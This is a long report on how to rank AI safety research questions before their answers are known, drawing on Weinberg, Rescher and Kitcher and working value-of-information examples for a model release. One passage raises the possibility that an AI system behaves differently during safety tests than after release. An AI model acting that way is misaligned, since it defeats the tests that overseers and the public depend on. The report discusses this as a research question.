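# Ranking AI safety research questions before their importance is known

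## What is being ranked, by whom, and three meanings of importance

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is laboratory work, such as testing whether a model (a trained AI system) will help a user build a weapon. Some is mathematics, and some concerns the rules that companies and governments should follow. The field has more questions than it has people or money to answer, so somebody has to choose among them before the answers are known.

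Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. One would test whether a particular model, due for release in the spring, can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The other would look for a mathematical theory of when a trained system comes to pursue goals that its training never rewarded. The projects cost the same, and capable people support both. The funder has to decide this month, but it will take five years, perhaps ten, to learn which project mattered.

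Each project starts from a research question, which here means a question precise enough that a funder could pay somebody to answer it. "How can AI be made safe?" is too vague, but "Does this model give untrained people more help making a pathogen than a search engine does?" is precise enough.

Funders rank AI safety research questions, and so do other people. Government institutes that test AI models decide which dangers to test for, safety teams inside AI companies decide what to study before the next release, and doctoral students choose thesis topics. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, described similar choices in the science of his day in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He wrote that the scientist decides what to work on, the research director decides which projects to push and which to kill, the government administrator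 decides what to support, and policy is the sum of these decisions. He warned that if scientists decline to choose, the legislature's budget committees will do it for them.

An advance ranking lists questions in order of expected importance before anyone has answered them. A retrospective assessment is a judgment of how much a question mattered, made after it has been answered. The funder has to act on an advance ranking, and other people will later use a retrospective assessment to judge the choice.

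### Three meanings of importance

People who call a research question important may mean quite different things by it.

Someone who calls a research question important may mean one of three things. The first, which this report calls knowledge revision, is how much the answer would make people replace some accepted beliefs and adjust others, rather than only add new ones. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher measured importance this way. The second is decision value, which is how much better some decision should turn out because somebody answered the question. The third is risk reduction, which is how much the answer lowers the probability or severity of harm from AI systems.

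These often go together, but not always. Suppose that before the pathogen test, the company's staff are already 95 per cent confident that the model is harmless in this respect, and the company's rule requires 98 per cent confidence for release. The test finds nothing wrong, and confidence rises to 98 per cent. The staff's beliefs have barely changed, but the result has determined whether the company can release the model. If the company would have ignored its rule and released the model whatever the test found, the same result would have had no decision value.

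If the theory holds only for idealised systems that nobody builds, no company will train or release a model differently because of it, even if it overturns most of what researchers believed about how training shapes a system's goals. Physics has a similar case. When physicists discovered that some particle interactions distinguish left from right (the "violation of parity"), they had to rethink the place of symmetry in nature. In *Two Open Letters*, a public exchange with Weinberg in 1964, Victor Weisskopf, who then ran the CERN laboratory in Geneva, argued that the discovery mattered a great deal. But he granted that it had little practical importance in any other discipline, beyond some help in working out the properties of nuclear energy levels.

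Decision value and risk reduction are easier to confuse. If a safety test finds no problems and the company therefore releases its model three months earlier, the result has improved a decision from the company's point of view but has not made anyone safer. The test's contribution to risk reduction was the chance, before anyone ran it, that it would find a problem and stop a dangerous release. Conversely, a simple technical fix that every developer adopts routinely could lower risk substantially without any single identifiable decision.

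Risk reduction can also be negative. A theory of how AI systems acquire their goals would help people trying to prevent bad goals, but it might help engineers trying to make systems more capable at least as much. If its main effect is to speed up those engineers, there is less time to find and fix dangers in the systems they build. The theory could then score very well on knowledge revision and still leave the world worse off.

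### Weinberg's criteria and Hamming's condition

Weinberg wrote because he expected research funding to stop growing. The United States government had spent $1.6 billion on research and development in 1950 and $14 billion, including space, in 1962. While budgets grew that fast, nobody had to turn anyone down. He thought the supply of really competent people might run out even before the growth stopped.

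Weinberg's criteria fall into two groups. The internal criteria are for judging how well scientists are doing the science, based on whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its people are good at their work. The three external criteria are for judging why anyone should pursue the field at all. Technological merit is usefulness for a technical end that society has already decided it wants. Scientific merit is how much a field contributes to, and illuminates, neighbouring fields. Social merit is relevance to human welfare and values. Weinberg held that the external criteria matter more, and that the usual panel of specialists is badly placed to apply them because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Specialists can judge whether a proposal is competent, but he also wanted people from neighbouring fields on the panel to help judge whether it is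 worth doing.

He then graded five fields. Molecular biology got the highest marks for readiness and people and an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics, the study of subatomic particles with large accelerators, had excellent people who knew exactly how to proceed, but he rated it poorly because it was remote from the other sciences and had "essentially nil" direct value to technology or welfare. He would not have minded if the field had been cheap, but it was taking brilliant people who could have done more elsewhere.

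Weisskopf wrote his letter in reply to that verdict. He accepted the criteria, including Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but disagreed about what they implied. For Weisskopf, a discovery bears on the rest of science if it changes how scientists see matter and space, even if no chemist ever uses it. Weinberg answered that few parts of science were waiting for the results of high-energy physics and could not progress without them. Their disagreement is very nearly the difference between knowledge revision and decision value, if "decision" includes what other scientists do next. A shared list of criteria therefore does not produce a shared ranking when one of its terms has two meanings. Neither man was neutral, either. Weisskopf mentioned his position at CERN, and Weinberg, who graded nuclear energy very highly, admitted to a passion for it.

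In Weinberg's terms, AI safety research is mostly a means to an end. Few people dispute that avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile, so the argument is about which research serves that end. Weinberg thought that most research with a practical aim can be connected to that aim beforehand, at least crudely. He regarded cases like the laser, whose usefulness became clear only after physicists had found the principle behind it, as exceptions. Ranking research questions in advance requires his view to be at least roughly right.

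In a sequel, which the reader's notes *Criteria for scientific choice I II* summarise, he argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with other research. By that standard, the pathogen test competes with something like paying companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, not with the mathematical theory.

Later advisers turned such lists into scores. Bromley (2003) drew on his time as science adviser to President George H. W. Bush to propose six questions in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, including how far the research could yield fundamental new understanding and how far it could affect other areas of science. A panel scores each from 1 to 10 and adds up the scores, optionally weighting them. None of the six covers whether anybody knows how to get the answer. Even if one did, adding the scores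 would let very high stakes make up for having no idea where to start.

The mathematician Richard Hamming held that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable way to attack it, however large the consequences of solving it. Antigravity would change the world, but by his standard it is not an important problem because nobody has a way to attack it. Weinberg took a similar view when he graded the behavioural sciences. He thought them deeply relevant to human life but doubted that their practitioners could see how to tackle the big questions, and he was content for their funding to stay small until they could.

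Hamming's condition is a useful check in AI safety, where the stakes of almost any question can sound enormous. But under this condition, a question can become important overnight because someone thinks of a method, even though its stakes haven't changed. Funders who applied the condition strictly would also never pay anyone to look for a method. Many funders therefore judge tractability, meaning how much progress they expect additional effort to produce, separately from importance. The mathematical theory may do badly on tractability today and still deserve a small grant to find out whether there is a workable method.

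### Important to whom

Weinberg wrote as if a field had merits of its own that a careful judge could identify. The philosopher Philip Kitcher came to deny this, and in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he gave up the idea of a single standard of scientific significance. *Science and the Common Good* (2002) identifies this as his main departure from his earlier views.

Kitcher's argument, as Brown (2010) explains in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, starts with maps. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out the hills, but it serves its purpose better than a topographic map would. No atlas could serve every purpose. Science is selective in the same way. Most truths are trivial, such as the arrangement of objects in an office from one hour to the next, and some are worth having because of the interests of the people who want them. Those interests include curiosity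 as well as practical needs, so Kitcher does not reduce significance to usefulness.

*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) shows that a truth is not significant merely because it leads to many further truths. A truth that helps people catalogue trivia does that too, and is not important for it. The further truths have to matter, and we need to know why they do. Ranking AI safety questions by knowledge revision alone has the same problem. The number of beliefs an answer overturns does little to establish the question's importance until someone says which beliefs are worth getting right.

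Kitcher pictured the way importance passes from one question to another as a "significance graph", a diagram in which arrows run from the things people care about for their own sake, through intermediate questions, to the narrow question a researcher is working on. Such a graph would be easy to draw for the pathogen test, but it would not help much with ranking because, as Magnus points out, it shows that a question matters and not how much it matters compared with another. For ranking, Kitcher turned to an imagined process of deliberation. Citizens learn about one another's preferences and agree on priorities, experts draw up research programmes that would serve those priorities, and the citizens then vote on which programme to pursue. A good funding system would match the result of this process, however it got there, and Kitcher did not propose that anyone actually carry the process out.

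Brown would judge a problem by which practice it disrupts, how important that practice is, and how badly the problem disrupts it, rather than by its connections to other work. Descartes' evil demon, which might be deceiving everyone about everything, has connections to every field of inquiry, but working scientists don't worry about it. A new area may have few links to existing work and still be very significant. Even a slight doubt about the side effects of vaccines is serious because vaccination is so important. If companies and governments come to rely on tests to decide which models are safe to release, then on Brown's account even a small reason to distrust those tests would be among the most important questions.

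Either way, the ranking depends on who is asking. A company with a release date, a government worried about bioterrorism and a mathematician could agree on every fact about the two projects and still order them differently. Someone's purposes can also give them reason not to pursue a question at all. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes his argument that some lines of inquiry should not be pursued. A ranking whose lowest score is zero cannot show that a question is worth avoiding.

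### Deadlines

A research result loses its decision value once the decision has been made. If the company releases its model in April and the pathogen test results arrive in June, they are too late to inform that release. They may still help with the next model if it is similar enough for them to apply.

AI systems can change a lot during a research project. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it would double about eight times during a two-year project, or four times at half the pace. A team that chooses a model to study in the first month will be reporting on a very outdated system by the end.

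This favours quick questions, and how strongly depends on when one expects the most important decisions to be made. Two people who disagree only about that timing may therefore fund different research. Someone who thinks companies will make those decisions within three years has good reason to fund the test. Someone who expects them in twenty years can wait for the theory, which isn't tied to a release date but must be ready before the people building the systems need it.

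A question can also lose its importance when somebody answers a different one. Magnus recounts that before the discovery of the bacillus that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, since the pattern might have been a clue to the cause. Once they had the bacillus, the question no longer interested them. Events outside science can also make a question less important. Bromley observed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed research priorities almost at once but left the criteria behind them largely valid. He advised committees to argue about criteria first and leave the priorities until the final budget decisions. As an example of what happens otherwise, he described American astronomers, who had so much success getting the government to fund their ranked list of projects in order that they became reluctant to reorder it, even when discoveries such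 as the accelerating expansion of the universe gave them reason to.

The clearest case of urgency in the exchange between Weisskopf and Weinberg is quantum mechanics. Weinberg wrote that in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, and that he would have seen great urgency in pursuing Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's ideas. He wrote this "admittedly in retrospect", with nearly forty years of results that nobody drawing up a budget in 1926 had.

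## Rescher's account of why a question's importance shows only afterwards

Weinberg judged quantum mechanics "admittedly in retrospect", and Nicholas Rescher's work implies that nobody could have judged it properly in any other way. Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, observed in *Importance in Scientific Discovery* (2001) that everyone thinks science must tell important work from unimportant work, but that almost nobody had studied systematically how to do so.

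### How much of the textbook would change

In *Epistemology* (2003), Rescher proposed a "seismological" standard that measures the importance of an accepted finding by how much scientists would have to rewrite if they gave it up. This might be the whole textbook, a chapter, a section, a paragraph, a sentence or only a footnote. He compared the standard to the Richter scale, on which each whole step stands for ground movement ten times as large. On such a scale, a finding whose loss would require rewriting a chapter is many times as important as one whose loss would require rewriting a paragraph.

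By this standard, revising existing knowledge counts for more than adding to it. Rescher thought significant scientific progress changes the framework itself, unlike filling in a crossword puzzle, which adds letters but leaves the grid as it was. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one more compound adds a fact. But when Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen, chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning materials release, along with the accepted "facts" about how materials release it.

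The size of an effect is a poor guide to how much it will change our theories. Rescher gave two examples from physics. Experimenters looked for a slight effect of the Earth's motion through the aether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Astronomers found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Both results ended up supporting Einstein's new accounts of space, time and gravity.

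However, the seismological standard measures how much depends on a finding now, which may differ from how much the finding changed when it arrived. Suppose engineers have always assumed that a certain steel keeps its strength in the cold, and a careful test confirms it, so nobody has to revise anything. If the engineers later had to give the finding up, they would have to revise a great deal, because they have relied on it to design bridges for decades. The finding ranks very high by Rescher's standard even though its discovery revised nothing. The revision that an answer causes on arrival is a more natural measure for choosing research questions, and it fits Rescher's description of major discoveries as "cartography-revising insights". The advantage of measuring how much depends on a belief is that people can estimate it today.

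### The argument

Together, Rescher's texts imply that a question's importance shows only afterwards, though he did not write them to advise funders. *Epistemology* supplies the standard of importance, and *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) supplies most of the claims about what nobody can predict.

1. A question is as important as the revision that its answer forces.
2. How much revision an answer forces depends on which answer it is and on what else people believe when it arrives.
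3. Nobody can foresee the answers that future science will give, and often nobody yet has the concepts needed to state them.
4. So nobody can know in advance how important a question is.

Mercury's orbit illustrates why the surrounding beliefs matter. Astronomers had known about its extra shift for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it in 1915. The discrepancy did not change, but it looked like a puzzle about one planet until someone had a rival to Newton's theory.

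Rescher argued that nobody can foresee future answers, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. He also pointed out that scientists often invent the necessary concepts along the way. Ancient scientists did not know the half-life of californium, a radioactive element, and would not have understood it if told. Even Newton could not have understood quantum physics without first learning the science developed in between.

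Rescher went further and claimed that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, because "its very unpredictability is a key component of importance". If that is a definition, the claim is partly true by definition. A discovery would lose some of its importance merely because somebody predicted it, and no case from the history of science could count against the rule. The definition isn't arbitrary, though, because people who already expect an answer have adjusted their beliefs to it and won't have to revise them much when it comes.

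The claim could also be empirical, meaning that the discoveries that forced the largest revisions were in fact the hardest to predict. To test this, someone would need a sample of discoveries chosen without regard to whether they were surprising, but Rescher offered striking individual cases instead.

### Hidden or not yet settled

"Importance shows only afterwards" can mean that a question's importance is already settled but unknown, or that it is not yet settled, like the result of next year's election.

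The pathogen test from the funder's choice has some of each. Once the company has trained the model, the amount of help it gives an untrained person is fixed, even if nobody has measured it. But how much the answer will change people's minds depends on what they believe when they hear it. If another team publishes a similar result a month earlier, the same outcome will change their minds much less.

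Rescher's remarks about prediction require only that a question's importance is hidden beforehand. But he measures a finding's importance against the beliefs around it, so its importance is also partly unsettled. A funder who must choose this month is equally ignorant in both cases but can respond differently. A small pilot study may uncover something hidden, but it cannot show what other researchers will publish next year, which could change the beliefs a finding is measured against. The funder can sometimes get the work finished before then by funding it sooner.

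### Forty beliefs or none

How important a question turns out to be differs from how important one should expect it to be, and concluding that nobody can know a question's importance in advance confuses the two.

Suppose a field has 100 accepted beliefs, and a question has two possible answers. One answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right and would overturn 40 of the beliefs. The other has a 90 per cent chance and would overturn none. When the answer arrives, people will look back and say that the question forced 40 revisions or that it forced none. Nobody will ever find that it forced four. But the expected revision was four all along:

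0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 0 = 4

A duller question that is certain to overturn three beliefs ranks below the risky question in advance, because the risky one would overturn four on average. Nine times out of ten, the duller question ranks higher in hindsight. The advance ranking was still right given what anyone knew, just as it can be right to buy fire insurance for a house that never burns down.

Suppose a funder pays for ten such risky questions, each in a separate field and independent of the others. The chance that all ten overturn nothing is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. In the other 65 per cent of cases at least 40 beliefs fall, which beats the 30 that ten dull questions would have overturned. Somebody who checks the ranking one question at a time will usually think that it failed, while somebody who checks the whole batch will usually think that it worked. (With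 gains from better decisions in place of overturned beliefs, the same kind of sum underlies the value of information, the formal measure of decision value.)

To do this sum, the funder needs a list of the possible answers, a probability for each, and an estimate of how much each would overturn, and any of these can be wrong. When the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, called it "highly improbable" that the atom held much usable energy. Rescher cites this to show how badly even the best-qualified people forecast science. Millikan was wrong about the probability, but somebody could state the question and see what was at stake long before the answer was known.

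### Answers and questions missing from the list

Overlooking a possible answer distorts the estimate of a question's importance more than misjudging a probability does. Suppose the field with 100 beliefs has overlooked a third answer, which has a 2 per cent chance of being right and would overturn 90 of them. That answer adds 1.8 to the original expected revision of four beliefs. A careful forecaster can set aside 2 per cent for "something else", but cannot tell whether that answer would overturn 90 beliefs or none.

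Rescher gives the example of the early Greek philosophers of Miletus, who asked which of air, earth, fire and water was the basic stuff of the world, and allowed for a fifth possibility, a neutral stuff in between. It did not occur to them that their inquiry rested on a mistaken idea of what an element is. If they had assigned probabilities to the five answers, these would have added up to 100 per cent even though none of the answers was true.

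Sometimes nobody has thought of the question itself. Rescher's main example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture of the disease. The chickens fell ill but recovered. He later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, and to his surprise they stayed healthy. Pasteur investigated why and discovered that inoculation with a weakened strain protects against a disease.

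No funder could have ranked "Why did those chickens survive?" first beforehand, because no chickens had survived yet. A funder who paid for research on chicken cholera would have got the discovery anyway, but would have had no reason to expect it. This supports Rescher. But Pasteur then switched to the new question because it seemed more promising, before he knew its answer. Its importance was visible as soon as the question arose. The case is strong evidence against a list of priorities drawn up once for the next ten years, but much weaker evidence against one that people revise whenever something odd happens in the laboratory.

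Rescher expected such surprises because of what he called Kant's Principle of Question Propagation. Immanuel Kant had written that every answer drawn from experience raises a fresh question, and Rescher concluded that science will never run out of questions. Answers lead to new questions because questions have presuppositions. "What is the half-life of californium?" presupposes that there is such an element and that it decays, so scientists can ask it only after they have established both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, each newly answered question adds a presupposition for at least one further question. The questions scientists can ask therefore change as drastically as their answers, and Rescher's *Question Dynamics* concludes that people in one era may solve a question that those in another could not have posed.

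A research agenda is a published list of questions or areas that a group proposes to work on or fund. It can contain only questions that the group can already state. An answer may be important partly because it lets people ask further questions, and those cannot be on the agenda yet. Even a perfect ranking of the listed questions would leave out this part of an answer's importance.

The funder's pathogen test has a short list of possible results: the model gives no extra help, a little or a lot. Nobody can write such a list for the mathematical theory, because it may need concepts that no one has yet. Rescher's argument is therefore much stronger against a confident ranking of the theory than against one of the test. A funder who ranks only by expected revision will be tempted to prefer questions like the test because their expected revision can be estimated, but that does not make them more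 important.

### Knowing the stakes without knowing the answer

People can sometimes tell that a question is important even when nobody can guess its answer. Suppose half the researchers in a field hold one theory and half hold a rival, and each side has built 40 further beliefs on its own theory. An experiment will decide between the two theories. Because the answer is so uncertain that the field is evenly split, everybody knows before the experiment that half the researchers will have to give up 40 beliefs, whichever theory wins.

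Rescher held that a forecast becomes safer as it becomes less detailed. Somebody looking at a tree may estimate its height at about 25 feet, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. "The answer to this question will change how researchers think about training" is a similarly vague forecast. It does not predict what the answer will be, so the argument that predicting a discovery in detail would already be making it does not apply. A funder choosing between two questions may need nothing more precise.

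The seismological standard can also help here if researchers apply it before starting the research. They can take something their field currently assumes and work out what people would have to rewrite if it were false. If the assumption proves true, little changes, but if it proves false, the amount of revision is roughly what they worked out. In the example of the 100 beliefs, this gives the figure of 40 and leaves only the 10 per cent to estimate.

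Suppose, for instance, that companies assume an AI system behaves the same way during safety tests as it will after release. If that were false, they would have to reconsider the safety case for every model they had released on the strength of such tests, along with any company rule or law that treats a passed test as sufficient. Researchers can list these consequences without knowing how the systems come to behave differently. A question about the assumption should then rank high even if most researchers think the assumption is probably sound, because the expected revision (its probability multiplied by its size) can still be large.

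The exercise shows how much would have to be given up if an assumption proved false, but not what would replace it, and the replacement may be the larger part of the change. A physicist in 1880 could have listed everything that depended on the aether without coming any closer to relativity. The exercise also works only for assumptions that people notice they are making. According to Rescher, the late nineteenth-century physicists who investigated the properties of the aether did not regard its non-existence as a realistic prospect, so they would have seen little reason to do the exercise, even though they could have.

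Rescher called this attitude a "normality bias" in science forecasting. He quoted the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who thought that almost all really new ideas look somewhat foolish at first. Experts who rank questions by how plausible they find the surprising answer will therefore tend to rank the most radical ones too low. Most foolish-looking ideas are foolish, though, so experts shouldn't move all of them up the list. The sensible correction is to estimate separately how likely an idea is to be right and how much would change if it were, even when the idea seems absurd.

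People have also misjudged which questions can be answered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but scientists later found out by analysing starlight. Rescher quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used the case to show the folly of saying that anything "can never be found out". The case matters for Hamming's rule that a problem is important only if somebody has a way to attack it, because Comte was right that nobody had a method but wrong to conclude that nobody would ever have one.

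### What Rescher thought predictable

Rescher argued that we cannot predict what science will discover. He was less sceptical about predicting how much it will discover, because that depends largely on effort, and effort is fairly predictable.

His rule for the volume is the law of logarithmic returns. It distinguishes information, which is roughly everything that scientists publish, from knowledge, which is the small part of first-rate importance. Knowledge grows in proportion to the logarithm of information:

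K ∝ log I

This means that each tenfold increase in information brings the same gain in knowledge. Going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 adds only as much knowledge as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Rescher illustrated the idea with the historian Edward Gibbon's remark that a year is a tenth of a person's remembered life at twenty but only a fortieth at fifty. If the value of new information likewise depends on its size relative to what people already have, knowledge grows as the logarithm of information.

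By Rescher's figures, the scientific literature grew by about 5 per cent a year for two centuries, doubling roughly every fifteen years. The logarithm of a quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate rises by the same amount each year, so his logarithmic law implies that major discoveries came at a steady pace while the effort behind them multiplied. If the effort stops growing, information accumulates by the same amount each year and major discoveries become rarer and rarer. Rescher still expected discoveries of equal importance to keep coming, each requiring more effort than the last. He rejected Peirce's view that later findings matter less and less, like further decimal places of a number already nearly known.

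Rescher's evidence for the steady pace is weak. He pointed to the number of awards for very large contributions, such as Nobel Prizes, to the size of encyclopedias and general textbooks, and to the number of recognised branches of science. But the Nobel committees give roughly the same number of prizes each year however many discoveries scientists make, and publishers won't let a textbook grow much longer than students are willing to read. These counts would look steady even if the pace of discovery had changed. A reviewer of his later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews noted that Rescher sometimes uses "knowledge" for information that forms an organised system and sometimes merely for high-quality information. The reviewer wondered whether Rescher's laws hold only because the meaning shifts to suit them.

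Even if the law is right, it only describes totals. A funder could use it to guess how many major findings a large budget will produce, but not to choose between two proposals. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. But the insurer also knows that a thatched roof is riskier than a slate one, and Rescher's argument doesn't rule out similar knowledge about research questions. For example, questions about widely shared assumptions might produce large revisions more often than other questions do. It would take evidence to show whether anyone has such knowledge.

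### Judging importance after the answer

Rescher also looked for ways to measure importance. In *Quality Retardation* (2006), a chapter of *Epistemetrics*, he wrote that major findings fill the textbooks and histories, while minor ones get "a footnote at best". One can therefore measure a finding's importance by how much space a well-made account of the subject gives it. He thought citations would also serve "in approximation, at least". Both measures fit his account, since nobody can apply them until the finding is published.

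The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected to the reasoning behind the citation measure. Rescher treats concepts and theories as tools and judges a tool by how often people use it. But a rarely used tool may matter more than a common one with a dozen substitutes if no other tool can do its job. Authors also cite work for political and social reasons, or to discredit it, so a charlatan with a fashionable idea can collect many citations. Rescher could reply that he means citations in an ideal treatise, one that mentions each finding as often as the subject requires. The reviewer answered that whoever writes such a treatise must already have judged what is important, so the citations cannot be evidence for that judgment.

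This is a serious objection to defining importance by citations. It is a weaker objection to using them as a rough sign of importance, which is all that "in approximation" implies, but it still matters when checking reviewers' forecasts against later citations. The textbook measure has the same weakness, because textbook authors decide how many pages a finding gets and may be following fashion or what they learned as students.

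Judging a question's importance takes foresight even after the question has been answered. In *Important Science* (2009), Casadevall and Fang quote Rescher on the need to separate the important from the unimportant. They propose four criteria to help journal reviewers do this: whether a finding is sizeable, practical, integrated and new. Even though reviewers have the results in front of them, Casadevall and Fang think importance is hard to ascertain because it takes "both subjective judgment and foresight". When a finding is new, most of the revision it will cause has yet to happen.

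It is also unclear when anyone could give a final verdict. Rescher argued that scientists in every period have seen their predecessors' theories as seriously mistaken, and that present theories are not exempt from the same judgment. He called this "Cognitive Copernicanism". A chemist in 1770 might have considered the phlogiston theory one of the great discoveries of the century, while a chemist in 1800 would probably have seen it as an error that Lavoisier had corrected. Both would have been judging in retrospect, but they would have disagreed because they were judging at different dates.

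So a retrospective assessment is also provisional, and whoever makes one has to choose how long to wait. This weakens the argument against advance rankings, which relies on a contrast between the two. If a judgment is worthless because later discoveries could overturn it, retrospective judgments are worthless too. If retrospective judgments are useful because they rest on more evidence, an advance ranking that rests on some evidence may also be useful, though less so.

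Rescher thought that we can still compare practical results after our theories change. An ancient Greek physician would have explained a fever by an imbalance of the humours and changed the patient's diet, while a modern doctor would look for a bacterial infection and prescribe an antibiotic. Neither would accept the other's explanation, but both could tell whether the fever had gone. Rescher therefore held that scientific progress shows most clearly in prediction and control, even though he measured the importance of discoveries by how much they revise. For AI safety, this suggests that judgments about which dangers research helped to prevent could outlast judgments about which theories it overturned, although a prevented disaster is much harder to observe than a cured fever.

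## Estimating what an answer would be worth

A funder who cares more about preventing harm than about revising theories can instead rank questions by their decision value, measured as the value of information. To calculate it, the funder lists the decision-maker's options, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the loss from each option in each state. The value of the answer is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.

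### A release decision

Suppose a company has to choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for repairs. The staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Otherwise it is sound. Releasing a misaligned model causes a loss of 100, releasing a sound one causes no loss, and a delay causes a loss of 15 either way. The losses can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars, as long as it is the same for all of them.

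Without research, the company compares two expected losses:

Release: 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10

Delay: 0.10 × 15 + 0.90 × 15 = 15

It releases the model and accepts an expected loss of 10. If it could find out for certain which kind of model it had, it would delay a misaligned one and release a sound one:

0.10 × 15 + 0.90 × 0 = 1.5

The certain answer cuts the expected loss from 10 to 1.5, so it is worth 8.5. In general, if L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s, and P(s) is the probability of that state, the expected value of perfect information is

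EVPI = min_a Σ_s P(s) L(a, s) − Σ_s P(s) min_a L(a, s)

In the first term the company picks one option for all the states, and in the second it picks after learning the state. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) explains that analysts use this figure as an upper limit on what to spend. Research into whether this model is misaligned cannot be worth more than 8.5 to this decision. A funder can therefore turn down a project that costs 9 without knowing how good the research would be, unless the research would also help with other decisions.

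Real research leaves some doubt. Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of misaligned models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound, so the test flags 70 misaligned models and 90 sound ones. About 44 per cent of the flagged models are misaligned. Releasing one would bring an expected loss of about 44, so the company delays it at a cost of 15. Of the 840 models that pass, 30 are misaligned, or 3.6 per cent, so the company releases them all. The 160 delays cost 2,400 and the 30 bad releases cost 3,000, which comes to 5,400, or 5.4 per model. The expected cost without the test is 10 per model, so the test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 per model.

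The formula for imperfect information adds the test result, x:

EVII = min_a Σ_s P(s) L(a, s) − Σ_x P(x) min_a Σ_s P(s | x) L(a, s)

Here P(s | x) is the probability of state s after the company sees result x. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same way, as the reduction in expected loss if the decision maker uses the signal optimally.

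The test may also not exist yet. If the research to develop it has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding before the release date, that research is worth 0.25 × 4.6 = 1.15, before subtracting its cost. However, these sums cover a single release. A method that worked equally well on ten similar models would be worth ten times as much, so a reusable tool may deserve a higher rank than a one-off finding that is worth more to the first decision.

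### When the answer would change nothing

The value of the test depends heavily on how likely the company thinks misalignment is. The losses and the test's accuracy are the same in every row below.

| Chance of misalignment | Best choice without research | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.25 | 1.55 |
| 10% | Release | 8.5 | 4.6 |
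| 15% | Either | 12.75 | 7.65 |
| 30% | Delay | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | Delay | 7.5 | 0 |

Delaying the release is the better choice if the chance of misalignment is above 15 per cent. If the company starts at 2 per cent, it would release the model even if the test flagged it, because the chance would rise only to 12.5 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, it would delay even if the model passed, because the chance would still be 25 per cent. The test is worth nothing in either case because the result would not change the company's decision, and it is worth most when the company is undecided between releasing and delaying.

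A funder who ranks questions by how likely the danger is will therefore misrank some of them. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four AI models make deployment decisions, with the option of first obtaining safety evidence at a cost. The models looked at the evidence more often when the possible harm was severe and less often when the evidence cost more. Raising the stated likelihood of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points. This isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since in the release example a perfect answer is worth 8.5 at 10 per cent and only 4.5 at 70 per cent.

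Charity funding provides a more extreme example. GiveWell recommends charities it thinks are at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* calculates what it would be worth to know GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness when choosing among these charities. GiveDirectly is almost certainly not the best of them, so the knowledge would pay for itself only if the decision involved about 7 trillion times as much money as the knowledge cost. A figure that large depends on the far tail of an assumed probability distribution, so it shows little more than that the knowledge would practically never pay for itself.

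The test's value also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the company would bear only 20 of the 100, and the public would bear the rest. Releasing a flagged model then costs the company 0.44 × 20, or about 9, which is less than the 15 for a delay, so it releases flagged models and the test protects nobody. If a law made the company liable for the whole 100, the same test would be worth 4.6 instead of nothing. A funder who wants to protect the public has to predict what the company will do with a result, which may differ from what it should do.

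None of these values is negative. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the general result that, under a broad range of conditions, a rational agent should expect to do at least as well by getting information before acting. The guarantee fails when the agent's choices change the probabilities of the states of the world, which often happens when the agent has a rival. For instance, if a competitor rushes out an untested model whenever the company delays its own, a test that causes more delays could leave everyone worse off.

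### Putting a price on catastrophe

The loss of 100 is the least certain number in the example. If a misaligned model could cause a global catastrophe, someone has to estimate the harm in the same units as the cost of a delay. According to Barrett, published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. If the loss were infinite, the company would delay every model that had any chance of being misaligned, and a test that could miss a misaligned model would be worth nothing.

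Barrett avoids having to put a price on a life by calculating how much a funder can lower the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Suppose the best known measure costs $100 million and lowers the annual probability by one in a million. A funder expects research to identify a measure at the same price that lowers it by 1.5 in a million. At the first measure's rate, that reduction would have cost $150 million, so the research is worth up to $50 million.

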